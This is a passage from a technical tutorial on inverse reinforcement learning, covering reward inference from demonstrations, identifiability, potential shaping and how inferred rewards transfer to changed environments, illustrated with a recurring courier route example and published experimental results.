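Gavenski and colleagues propose measuring how far from its training conditions a policy still works. They define a distance between environments, such as the number of items that must be added to or deleted from one environment's description to produce the other's. The *generalisation boundary* is the largest distance at which the success rate is still above a chosen level, such as 90%. Two policies with the same average success rate can differ greatly on this measure. The boundary can hide a failure at a middle distance if success recovers further out, so it is safer to plot the success rate at every distance. The number of edits is also a poor guide to difficulty, since closing the courier's bridge is a single deletion but makes her cloned policy useless.

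The comparison of error rates tests the model only on the kinds of change that distinguish the held-out environments from the rest. If all 20 homes have taps that open to the left, no way of dividing them will show how the model handles a tap that opens to the right. Anyone who expects the model to encounter such taps needs to install one in a test home and test the model on it.

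## Inferring a utility function and planning with it

IRL offers a way to handle a change that no demonstration covers. It has two stages:

1. Infer a reward function R from the demonstrations, using the transition law T of the environment where the demonstrator acted.
2. Replace T with the transition law of the new environment and plan there with the same R. The resulting policy is the forecast of what the demonstrator will do, or the learner's own way of doing the task.

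The second stage is ordinary planning, and its result can only be as good as the reward function it uses. Most of the difficulty is in the first stage, because many reward functions fit the same record and an algorithm has to return one of them or a distribution over them. For example, if the record shows the courier always crossing the bridge, the main IRL algorithms produce different forecasts for the morning when the bridge closes.

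### Inequalities from optimal choices

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell began with the case where the demonstrator acts optimally and we know its whole policy. An optimal action has the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. If the reward depends only on the current state, the immediate part is the same for every action and cancels. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the resulting condition. If the demonstrator takes action a* in state s, then for every other action a

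Σ T(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where each sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of following the demonstrator's policy from there. Once we know the policy and the transition law, V is a linear function of the rewards. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality, and the feasible set contains every reward function that satisfies all of them.

For the courier's choice of road, the inequalities again give *c* ≥ −15. Her choice after the closure switches at *c* = 5, and the inequalities allow values on both sides of that point, so the planner cannot predict what she will choose.

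The feasible set also always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing the reward function that separates the observed policy most clearly from the alternatives, which linear programming can find efficiently. In the courier's case, the bridge beats the next best road by 15 + *c* or by 20, whichever is smaller. This margin reaches its maximum of 20 at *c* = 5 and stays there for every larger *c*. To get a single answer, we could subtract a penalty of λ|*c*|, which favours small values, but we would have to choose λ ourselves because the courier's behaviour doesn't determine it. If λ is below 1, the best choice is *c* = 5, where the ring road and the back road tie. If λ is above 1, the best choice is *c* = 0, and the forecast is the ring road.

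### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng avoided the choice between reward functions by asking for less. In their weighted-sum reward, R(s) = w · φ(s), φ(s) lists the known features of a state and w their unknown weights. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is just w · μ(π). For a learner whose feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, the difference in value is

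|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖ ≤ ε

as long as the weight vector has length at most 1. This holds for every such w, including the true one, so the learner never needs to find out which one is true. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal either. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
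3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true weights, but the algorithm doesn't identify which one. A person can inspect the policies and choose one, or the learner can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features as close as possible to the demonstrator's.

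The number of demonstrations that guarantees success depends on the number of features, not the number of states, so a larger environment with the same features does not need more demonstrations. By Abbeel and Ng's worst-case bound, about 12,000 demonstrations are enough with 10 features to come within 10% of the largest possible value with 95% confidence.

The guarantee no longer holds when the bridge closes, because no open road matches the features of the courier's old trip. Choosing the road with the closest features can't make up for the missing weight, because which road is closest depends on the units. The ring road is closer to her old trip if we measure time in minutes, but the back road is closer if we measure it in hours.

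### Maximum-entropy IRL

Many different policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature expectations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by taking the probability distribution over runs that has the greatest entropy, meaning the one that is least committed to anything beyond the matched features. When actions have certain outcomes, this distribution is

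P(run | w) = exp(w · f(run)) / Z(w)

where f(run) is the run's total of each feature and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible runs. A run with a higher reward is exponentially more likely, and runs with equal reward are equally likely. The formula is therefore also a behavioural model, in which the demonstrator makes mistakes but makes costly ones less often.

Fitting the weights is now a maximum-likelihood problem. The log-likelihood of one run is w · f(run) − log Z(w). The derivative of the first term is the run's own features, and the derivative of log Z(w) is the average of the features that the model expects. Averaged over the demonstrations, the gradient is

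observed feature counts − expected feature counts

If the courier passes more cafés than the model predicts, the fitting procedure raises the weight on cafés until the two counts match. Each step of the procedure uses the current weights to plan backwards from the end of the task, then runs the resulting policy forwards to count its features.

Suppose the courier chooses each road with probability proportional to exp(utility / 5), so that 5 minutes is the scale of her mistakes. At *c* = 0, the predicted share of trips with a café is 95.3% and the recorded share is 100%, so the gradient is positive and *c* rises. The gradient stays positive however large *c* gets, because the model always gives the ring road some probability. The estimate of *c* therefore goes to infinity, and the model predicts with near certainty that she will take the back road after the closure.

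That confidence comes from the assumed scale of mistakes. Under the same model, she would take the back road on about 18 of 1,000 mornings, so a record with no such trips suggests that she makes fewer mistakes than we assumed. As the scale shrinks towards zero, the model approaches perfect optimality and our conclusion returns to *c* ≥ −15.

We could learn more from a less perfect record. Suppose that in 1,000 mornings she took the bridge 936 times, the ring road 47 times and the back road 17 times. The bridge and the back road differ only by 20 minutes, so the ratio of their counts gives the scale of her mistakes as 20 / log(936/17), or about 5 minutes. The ratio of bridge to ring road then gives 15 + *c* = 5 × log(936/47), so *c* is about 0. This calculation assumes that her detours are mistakes. If she took the ring road on those 47 mornings to visit her mother, the estimate of *c* is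 wrong.

With this record, the utility model predicts that she will take the ring road on 73% of mornings once the bridge has closed. Rescaling a cloned policy's two remaining frequencies gives the same forecast (47/64). Under this behavioural model, closing a road never changes the relative probabilities of the others, so inferring *c* makes no difference here. The forecasts differ when the roadworks lengthen the bridge crossing to 40 minutes. The cloned policy still predicts that she will take the bridge on 94% of mornings, while the utility model predicts about 4%.

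Random outcomes require a change to the formula. Suppose a ferry takes 5 minutes half the time and 45 minutes otherwise, an average of 25. If we weight each possible crossing by its probability times exp(utility / 5), the ferry gets the same total weight as a road that always takes 8.5 minutes. The fast crossings dominate the sum, as if the courier could choose to be lucky. *Maximum causal entropy* IRL corrects this by letting each action depend only on what the agent knows when it acts. With rewards measured on the scale of the agent's mistakes, its policy is

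Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where the sum in the second line runs over actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called this the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Route choice was an early application. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) fitted a model to over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. The model predicted a driver's next turn and the whole route to a known destination. It could also infer an unknown destination from the first part of a trip.

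### Keeping a distribution over reward functions

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It starts from a prior probability for each reward function and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R)

Their likelihood gives each action a probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions and Q* assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on. The main difference from the maximum-entropy IRL likelihood is that there the agent expects to keep making mistakes.

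Suppose the courier never errs and we initially consider every *c* from −20 to 20 minutes equally likely. Her record rules out values below −15 and leaves the others equally likely. She will take the back road after the closure if *c* exceeds 5, which now has probability 15/35, or 43%. With a prior from −20 to 30, the probability would be 25/45, or 56%. Her record rules out the same values in both cases, so the forecasts differ only because the priors do.

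A distribution that has hardly moved from the prior is still the most useful answer so far, because it shows that the record can't settle the matter. The largest-margin rule returned a tie or the ring road, and maximum likelihood with a fixed scale of mistakes returned the back road, but neither showed this.

### Separating the reward from the transition law

A reward function can fit the demonstrations perfectly and still contain information about the old environment. In *potential shaping*, we pick any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

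r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run the added terms cancel in pairs, apart from −Φ(s₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. So the best policy doesn't change, and demonstrations by an optimal agent can't be used to distinguish r̂ from r.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain why this matters for transfer in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the learned reward depends on state and action, the shaping term contains Φ of the state the action used to lead to. Suppose the inferred reward includes a bonus for turning towards the bridge, because that turn used to put the courier 10 minutes from the customer. After the roadworks, the turn puts her 40 minutes away but the bonus is the same, so a planner that uses this reward may still send her to the bridge.

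Their method, adversarial IRL or AIRL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The policy acts in the environment, and the classifier estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here f is the function to be learned. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), so the policy learns to achieve a high total f while keeping its actions varied. Training ends when the policy behaves like the demonstrator and the classifier can't tell them apart. At that point D = ½ and f = log π, so with no restriction on f, the learned "reward" only restates the demonstrator's policy.

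To prevent this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h can absorb the shaping, while g can depend only on the state. After training, h is discarded and g is kept as the reward. This g provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, actions have deterministic outcomes and the states are sufficiently connected. The first condition excludes a demonstrator who dislikes effort itself.

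### Altered mazes and bodies

Fu and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. The demonstrations go around the left side of a wall, and in the test the only way past is on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and then two of its front legs are shrunk and disabled. The demonstrator was a program trained on a reward that the learner couldn't see. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

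| | Altered maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Imitation policy, moved unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

The imitation policy came from GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which also trains a policy against a classifier but doesn't recover a reward. In the maze, the state-only reward was nearly as good as the true one. The disabled ant learned to turn around and crawl on its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown, but it scored less than half of what was possible with the true reward. An inferred reward that could depend on actions did no better in the maze than the old policy, so the benefit came from restricting the reward to states.

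The comparison favours the reward in one respect, because the learner with a reward could practise in the altered environment until it found a new policy, while the GAIL policy had to work there immediately. This advantage fairly reflects what a reward is for, since a learner needs one to practise towards, but it doesn't help someone who can neither practise in the new environment nor simulate it. The scores also measure how well the task went, not whether a demonstrator with two disabled legs would have crawled in the same way.

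### Rewards that fit only the demonstrated paths

AIRL's reward still worked after the transition law changed, but it can fail when the starting points or goals change. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods overfit. The likelihood improves when demonstrated states get a high reward and other states a low one, so a flexible reward function ends up high along the demonstrations and low everywhere else. A learner far from the demonstrations then can't tell from the reward which way to go.

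They demonstrated this with a point that has to move to the centre of a plane, given four demonstrations from different directions. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward along the four paths. A new policy trained on that reward from starting positions between the arms of the X ended an average distance of 0.53 from the goal, compared with 0.04 for their own method. Even exact maximum-entropy IRL, with Z computed over the whole space, ended at 0.36. With three times as much training, the AIRL policy came within 0.08, so the reward peaked in roughly the right place but was hard to learn from.

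BC-IRL trains a policy with the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the demonstrator's, and adjusts the reward to reduce that difference. During training, the policy reaches states the demonstrator never visited, so the reward has to be useful there too.

Szot and colleagues then used a simulated robot arm with seven joints that had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations had goals inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the tests drew goals from larger cubes. The table shows the percentage of successes:

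| Side of test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Cloned policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100 | 96 | 86 | 88 |
| 40 cm | 100 | 94 | 56 | 58 |
| 55 cm | 76 | 34 | 35 | 37 |

Only about 5% of the largest cube lies inside the original one. In the largest cube, plain cloning did as well as AIRL, even though the AIRL policy, unlike the cloned one, had been trained there. Training there also accounts for a good part of BC-IRL's lead, since without it, the policy BC-IRL had learned on the original goals succeeded 48% of the time.

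Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, take on a harder version of the problem, in which the learner has only a few demonstrations of the task it must do. It also has many demonstrations of related tasks and can practise the target task. Their nine tasks include finding a goal in a maze, stacking blocks and opening a drawer, with objects and starting positions that vary. The reward has two parts:

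reward = d(s, a) + λ[ p(s) − p(s′) ]

The first part, d, is a classifier's estimate of whether a demonstrator of this task would take the action. The classifier learns partly from the related tasks. The second part uses p, an estimate of the number of steps to the nearest demonstrated state, and rewards the learner for getting closer. It has the form of potential shaping without discounting, so it can guide a learner that has left the demonstrated states back to them without changing which policy is best.

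This method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, while the best cloning method, which had also trained on the related tasks, succeeded 40.7% of the time. The older adversarial methods did worse than cloning, with 35.9% for GAIL and 26.1% for a version of AIRL that used the related tasks. Liu and Zhang suggest that when demonstrations are scarce and conditions vary, a reliable reward is harder to infer than a policy. The gap narrowed when data was abundant. With 200 demonstrations of the target task, their method averaged 85% on five tasks and the standard methods, including cloning, averaged 70%, which they don't consider a clear advantage.

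The reward in this experiment measures resemblance to the demonstrator. It would help a robot open a drawer in an unfamiliar position, but it contains no trade-off like the courier's between minutes and cafés, and nobody could use it to predict what the demonstrator would do if the drawer were locked. In all these simulations, the researchers also chose tasks with a definite goal that every demonstration reached. In such tasks, a reward that points to the goal transfers well even if it captures little else about what the demonstrator wants.

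### Route planning in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the largest published application, a reward function for road segments fitted to the routes that users drove while the app was navigating. The road network has about 200 million states. A segment's features include its predicted travel time, length, surface, speed limit and road type.

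Here the "new environment" is a new destination. Each destination makes a different decision problem, because the best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A policy stored as a table would need an entry for every combination of junction, turn and destination. On this network, that is 200 million times as many entries as for a single destination. The reward for using a road segment is the same wherever the driver is going, so Google can compute it once for each segment, store it, and use a fast route-finding program to find each requested route. A learned policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

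Training took the most computation because maximum-entropy IRL has to consider all routes to a destination, including absurd ones. The researchers cut the network into regions and fitted a separate reward function for each. They also developed an algorithm that models the driver as noisy for the first H steps away from the recorded route and as a perfect optimiser after that. The algorithm is equivalent to Bayesian IRL when H = 1 and to maximum-entropy IRL when H is unlimited. A small H takes less computation because a standard shortest-path algorithm can handle the rest of the trip.

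Worldwide, the inferred reward reproduced 49.6% of driving routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed combination of travel time and penalties. The reported relative improvement was 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers, for which data were available only in some cities. In those cities, the driving accuracies of Bayesian IRL, maximum-entropy IRL and the new algorithm differed by less than half a percentage point when all three used the most flexible reward function. Replacing a plain weighted sum of features with that function raised the new algorithm's accuracy from 45.5% to 50.3%. On this problem, therefore, the flexibility of the reward function mattered more than how exactly the drivers' mistakes were modelled.

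These results show that an inferred reward can beat one that engineers designed by hand, on real people and at very large scale. The comparison included no cloned policy, so it doesn't test whether an inferred reward beats cloning. The argument against cloning here is the storage and computation it needs. The drivers were also following the app's directions when they made the recorded trips, so some of the inferred "preferences" may reflect the old routing system rather than the drivers.

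### IRL and cloning in an unchanged environment

If the environment stays the same, the learner only has to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, and a reward function is another way to describe it. Setting R(s, a) = log π(a | s) turns any policy π into a reward function. At the last step of the task, the maximum-causal-entropy formulas give V(s) = log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, so the resulting policy is π again. The future value is therefore zero one step earlier, and the same calculation recovers π at that step and every step before it. An IRL algorithm that may choose among all such rewards is therefore doing behavioural cloning.

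*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves this equivalence in general. It also shows that when actions have deterministic outcomes, maximum-entropy IRL with a restricted set of rewards gives the same answer as maximum likelihood over the policies that those rewards produce. When outcomes are random, the two methods agree with unlimited data but can differ on a finite sample, because chance events in the demonstrations affect them differently.

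Earlier guarantees suggested that IRL needs more demonstrations than cloning, even though IRL uses the transition law and cloning doesn't. The error bound for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of demonstrations, so ten times the data reduced it to about a third. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, for a reward with *d* weighted features, the error shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*, so ten times the data reduces it to a tenth. The error here measures the distance between the demonstrator's distribution of whole runs and the learner's. Foster and colleagues had already proved the same rate for cloning with a policy built from *d* features.

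The remaining difference is how simply each method can describe the behaviour. If the values a courier places on a minute and a café explain all of their routes between thousands of addresses, IRL has a small *d* and needs less data. Another courier may follow a simple rule, such as always turning left at the church, that no sensible weighting of minutes and cafés would produce. Cloning can learn that rule quickly, while IRL cannot learn it from those features. Both guarantees assume that the true behaviour lies within the chosen class, or close to it.

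IRL can have a further advantage when performance is scored by a weighted sum of the chosen features. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, the learner then needs to match only the demonstrator's feature totals, not the details of its runs. This doesn't help with predicting individual actions.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory. On four standard control tasks with no change of environment, Fu and colleagues found a negligible difference between AIRL and GAIL. An ordinary running ant scored 1,239 with AIRL and 1,359 with GAIL, and a simulated cheetah scored 1,840 and 1,643. Restricting AIRL to a state-only reward, which had made transfer possible, reduced the cheetah's score to 892, about half of the demonstrator's 1,811. A modeller who expects no change of environment is better off without this restriction.

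### What the method requires

Unlike cloning, every IRL algorithm described above needs some access to the environment. Ng and Russell's inequalities contain the transition law. Adversarial methods don't need a formula for it, but they must let a partly trained policy act thousands or millions of times in the real environment or a simulator. The second stage, planning, requires the same access to the new environment, so even a perfect reward function can't produce a forecast for a situation that nobody can describe or simulate.

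Most algorithms also have to plan repeatedly, solving a complete planning problem each time they adjust the reward and then discarding the solution. A shorter planning horizon reduces the work, but Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu explain in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the horizon also affects how accurate the inferred reward is. A planner with a 15-minute horizon would account for the drawback of the courier's ring road but might miss a café 20 minutes along the back road.

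Inferring a reward also requires deciding what it may depend on. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that much of the earlier work used features fixed in advance, which lets a reward transfer between settings that share those features. Their neural network can combine features in ways that a weighted sum can't, but this freedom also lets more reward functions fit the same record. Szot and colleagues' X-shaped rewards are an example of what can go wrong.

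An omitted feature may do no harm until the environment changes. Abbeel and Ng proved that if their features miss part of the true reward, the learner's loss is at most proportional to the size of the missing part, though in the old environment it may be much smaller. If the courier hates hills and the bridge is flat, a model without hills predicts her perfectly. But if the back road is steep, the model's forecast after the closure is wrong even if its value of *c* is right.

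Planning makes errors in an inferred utility function worse because the planner searches for whatever scores highest, including states where the score is wrong. In Liu and Zhang's experiments, the learner succeeded in just 14.6% of attempts when its reward was a fixed classifier trained only on recorded demonstrations. Liu and Zhang attribute the failure to policies that exploited the classifier's errors. Their method keeps updating the classifier with the learner's latest behaviour, labelled as not the demonstrator's. This correction can be made only while the learner is still practising, and it requires demonstrations of the same task to show what success looks like.

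## Collecting demonstrations that narrow down the utility function

More records from the same environment improve our estimate of the demonstrator's policy, but they can't single out its reward function, because many reward functions would explain the policy even if we knew it perfectly. To learn more about the reward function, we need records made under other conditions, and some conditions are far more informative than others.

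### What a complete policy leaves open

A reward function over states and actions contains |S| × |A| numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A policy contains only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The policy therefore always leaves one number per state undetermined. With 20 states and 5 actions, we would be trying to infer 100 rewards from 80 probabilities.

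The maximum-causal-entropy formulas show what those numbers are. For a demonstrator that follows them, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

If we know π and T exactly, we can choose any number V for each state, and the formula gives a reward function under which the demonstrator would follow π. Setting V to 0 everywhere gives log π, which only restates the policy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) fully describes the reward functions behind a given policy of this kind.

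If we lower V by Φ(s) in each state, the reward changes by γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is potential shaping, averaged over the next states. It doesn't change behaviour because a later penalty cancels each bonus.

Demonstrations from an agent that never makes mistakes narrow down the utility function even less. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which reward functions fit the demonstrations under each of the common behavioural models. All the reward functions that fit a noisy demonstrator rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. Records of a perfect optimiser reveal only which policy is best, so the reward functions that fit them can rank the other policies differently, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. This is why the courier's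 occasional detours gave us information about *c* that a year of perfect bridge crossings could not.

### When the transition law changes

Shaping is harmless only if each action still leads to the same place as before. Suppose the courier's *c* is 0, and at the first junction a left turn leads to the bridge and a right turn to the ring road. Let Φ be 20 at the near end of the bridge and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 1. Shaping then adds 20 to her reward for turning left and subtracts 20 for riding on from the near end of the bridge. Her total reward is still −10 by the bridge and −25 by the ring road, so no record of her trips can distinguish the two reward functions.

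Now the city rebuilds the junction so that left leads to the ring road and right to the bridge. Her true utility is −25 for turning left and −10 for turning right, so she should turn right. The shaped reward function still adds 20 for turning left, but it now subtracts 20 after the right turn instead of the left. The total is −25 + 20 = −5 for left and −10 − 20 = −30 for right, so a planner that uses this function turns left.

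The bonus would cancel under any transition law if it depended on arriving at the bridge instead of on turning left. But letting rewards depend on the next state introduces another ambiguity, because behaviour depends only on the average reward over next states. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a robot on a slippery grid tries to step right and is equally likely to land straight to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Its other moves slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any landing on the right and −1 for any landing on the left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down. On a dry grid, where every move goes straight, the robot would go left under the second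 function instead of right.

Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen after any change in the transition law, even a tiny one at a single state. The feasible set always contains reward functions that are as far apart in the new environment as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. A change in the discount factor has the same effect. Suppose shaping adds 990 to one step and subtracts 1,000 from the next. With γ = 0.99 these cancel, but with γ = 0.98 a bonus of 10 remains, which may change the choice.

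These are worst cases. The damaging reward functions often contain very large bonuses and penalties, and an IRL algorithm biased toward small rewards may never return them. The result for small changes in the transition law also relies on rewards that depend on the next state, and Skalse and Abate note that it no longer applies if we can rule those out. The theorems establish that the records don't exclude the damaging reward functions, so we need something else to exclude them.

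### Forecasts that the ambiguity doesn't affect

Sometimes every reward function that fits the records gives the same forecast, so we don't need to know which one is true. Economists call such a forecast identified. In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) worked out when forecasts are identified for a noisy agent that plans ahead. They assume that the agent chooses each option at least some of the time, and that the analyst knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.

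| Change in the agent's situation | Do all fitting reward functions agree on the new behaviour? |
|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to some rewards, such as a toll or subsidy | Yes |
| Removing an option and leaving the others as they were | Yes |
| Raising one option's rewards by a percentage | No |
| Adding an option | Only if it is a suitable mixture of existing ones |
| Changing the transition law | Only under restrictive conditions |

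Potential shaping explains the pattern. Adding a toll or removing an option leaves every hidden bonus and its later charge in place, so they still cancel. A percentage increase to one option also scales up that option's share of the shaping, so the charges elsewhere no longer match it. A new transition law separates bonuses from their charges, as at the rebuilt junction.

The courier's record of 1,000 mornings with detours falls under the second row. The utility model and the rescaled policy model both predict that she will take the ring road on 73% of mornings once the bridge closes, and their predictions would match whichever reward function we picked from the feasible set. Her perfect record doesn't fall under that row because she never chose the other two roads.

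Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested how much this matters using records of American farmland, where owners decide whether to plant crops and pay a cost to switch land from one use to another. An earlier model had set some switching costs to zero because the land-use records couldn't determine them. Land resale prices gave extra evidence of what the fields were worth to their owners, and contradicted the zeros. The old and corrected models still gave the same forecast of how land use responds in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But their forecasts differed, and could even point in opposite directions, for a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a fertiliser tax. Checking only the fit to past choices would not have revealed this problem.

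We can still predict the agent's behavior after some changes in the transition law if we can assume more about the reward function. Crop prices and market demand, for example, do not depend on what one farmer or firm does. If we know the form of their effect on rewards, we can determine its size from the records, and the forecast is then identified even when prices become more volatile. This depends on the assumed form being correct.

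Forecasting how much better or worse off a change makes people is harder than forecasting how they will respond. Both forecasts are identified for the additive changes in the first row, but in general an identified forecast of behaviour doesn't guarantee an identified forecast of welfare.

### Knowing the reward up to a constant

If we don't know which transition laws the model will meet, we must know the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this condition, which they had earlier proved necessary and sufficient. Adding *k* to every reward raises the value of every policy by *k*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it can't change which policy is best. This holds when all runs last equally long, but if a trip ends on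 arrival, adding a positive *k* for each minute would favour slow roads.

One way to meet the condition is to assume, as AIRL does, that the reward depends only on the state. For two such reward functions to differ by shaping, all actions available in a given state must lead to the same average Φ. If the actions lead to sufficiently different next states, only a constant Φ satisfies this requirement. The assumption requires no new data, but it may be false.

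The other way is to observe demonstrators with the same reward function under two transition laws, T₁ and T₂. Demonstrations under either law alone cannot rule out shaping that cancels under that law, but the two sets together rule out all shaping except what cancels under both.

A matrix test shows whether anything other than a constant remains. Let E − γT be a table with one row for each pair of state and action and one column for each state, where E has a 1 if the row belongs to the column's state and a 0 otherwise. Each column lists how the inferred rewards change if we raise V by 1 in that state. Placing the tables for the two laws side by side gives 2|S| columns. At least one is always redundant, because both halves can produce a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proved that the records determine the reward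 up to a constant if and only if that is the only redundancy:

rank [ E − γT₁ , E − γT₂ ] = 2|S| − 1

The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The same work gives a corresponding test for three transition laws, for use when two are not enough.

Two environments pass the test only if they differ in what one action does compared with another. Their transition laws can be very different without meeting this requirement. Suppose every action leads to state 0 with probability 75% in one environment and 25% in the other. The agent's choices don't affect the next state in either environment, so both allow exactly the same shaping.

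A third option is to keep the transition law the same and observe demonstrators with two different discount factors. A bonus and penalty that cancel at one discount factor usually don't at another, and Cao and colleagues showed that this can also determine the reward up to a constant. But this requires knowing each demonstrator's discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts John Rust's result that choices don't reveal the discount factor without further restrictions. In a toy problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), two demonstrators' policies were compatible with every pair of discount factors tried, each pair with its own reward function. About 40% of those reward functions generalised badly to new tasks.

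### Environments that are barely different enough

The rank test assumes that we know both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a small example to show how misleading the test can be when we only have demonstrations. The example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, and γ = 0.9. The demonstrators earn a reward of 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. Suppose an IRL algorithm returns the negative of this reward, which is −1 in state 1 and still nothing in state 0.

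In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the agent does, so the demonstrator has no reason to prefer either action and picks at random. It would also pick at random if its reward were negated, so the negated reward explains this behaviour perfectly.

The second environment leads to state 0 with probability 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. This gives the demonstrator a slight reason to avoid that action. Any β above zero satisfies the rank test, so knowing both policies exactly would rule out the negative reward. But if β is 0.01, the demonstrator avoids action 0 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.8% under the negative reward. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would take about 50,000 recorded choices in that state.

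In the third environment, an agent in state 0 can stay or leave, and an agent in state 1 remains there for good. The demonstrator would hurry to state 1. A learner with the negative reward stays away from it, leaving state 0 only about 4% of the time at each step. The score here is the one that the demonstrator maximises, which includes a bonus for varied actions. Starting from state 0, the demonstrator would score 15.48 and the learner 5.85. From state 1 they score the same, so over both starting points the learner loses about 4.81 on average. (The paper's formula for the third environment names state 1 where it should name state 0, but 4.81 is the loss in the environment described here.)

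Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different the environments are. If we ignore constants, the reward functions that fit one demonstrator in a two-state problem form a straight line through the true reward. A second environment gives a second line, and the lines cross at the truth. With limited data, each line widens into a band, and all we know is that the true reward lies where the bands overlap. If the lines cross at an angle θ and each band extends a distance *w* to either side, the inferred reward can be as far from the truth as

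w / sin(θ/2)

This is 1.4 times *w* at a right angle and 115 times *w* at one degree, although the rank test gives the same result in both cases.

With more states, the lines become higher-dimensional spaces with several *principal angles* between them. The smallest is always zero because both spaces contain the constants, so the second smallest is the one that matters. The guaranteed limit on the loss in any new environment is proportional to

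ε / sin²(θ₂/2)

where θ₂ is that second angle and ε is how far the demonstrators fall short of the best possible score under the inferred reward. We can compute the angles from the transition laws alone, before recording anyone.

The limit is much more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for deciding how much data to collect. It also contains a constant that can be enormous. With γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a moderately noisy demonstrator, one factor in the constant is e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constant tends to be large and note that it covers the worst case. The constant grows as the demonstrator becomes more reliable, because reliable demonstrators seldom reveal how they rank the inferior options.

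They also give a more hopeful result for someone who has records from only one environment. If rewards are bounded, the inferred reward function works approximately under transition laws close to the old one, in the sense that the largest principal angle between the old and new laws is small. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because bounding the rewards excludes the huge bonuses and penalties that small changes in the transition law would otherwise expose.

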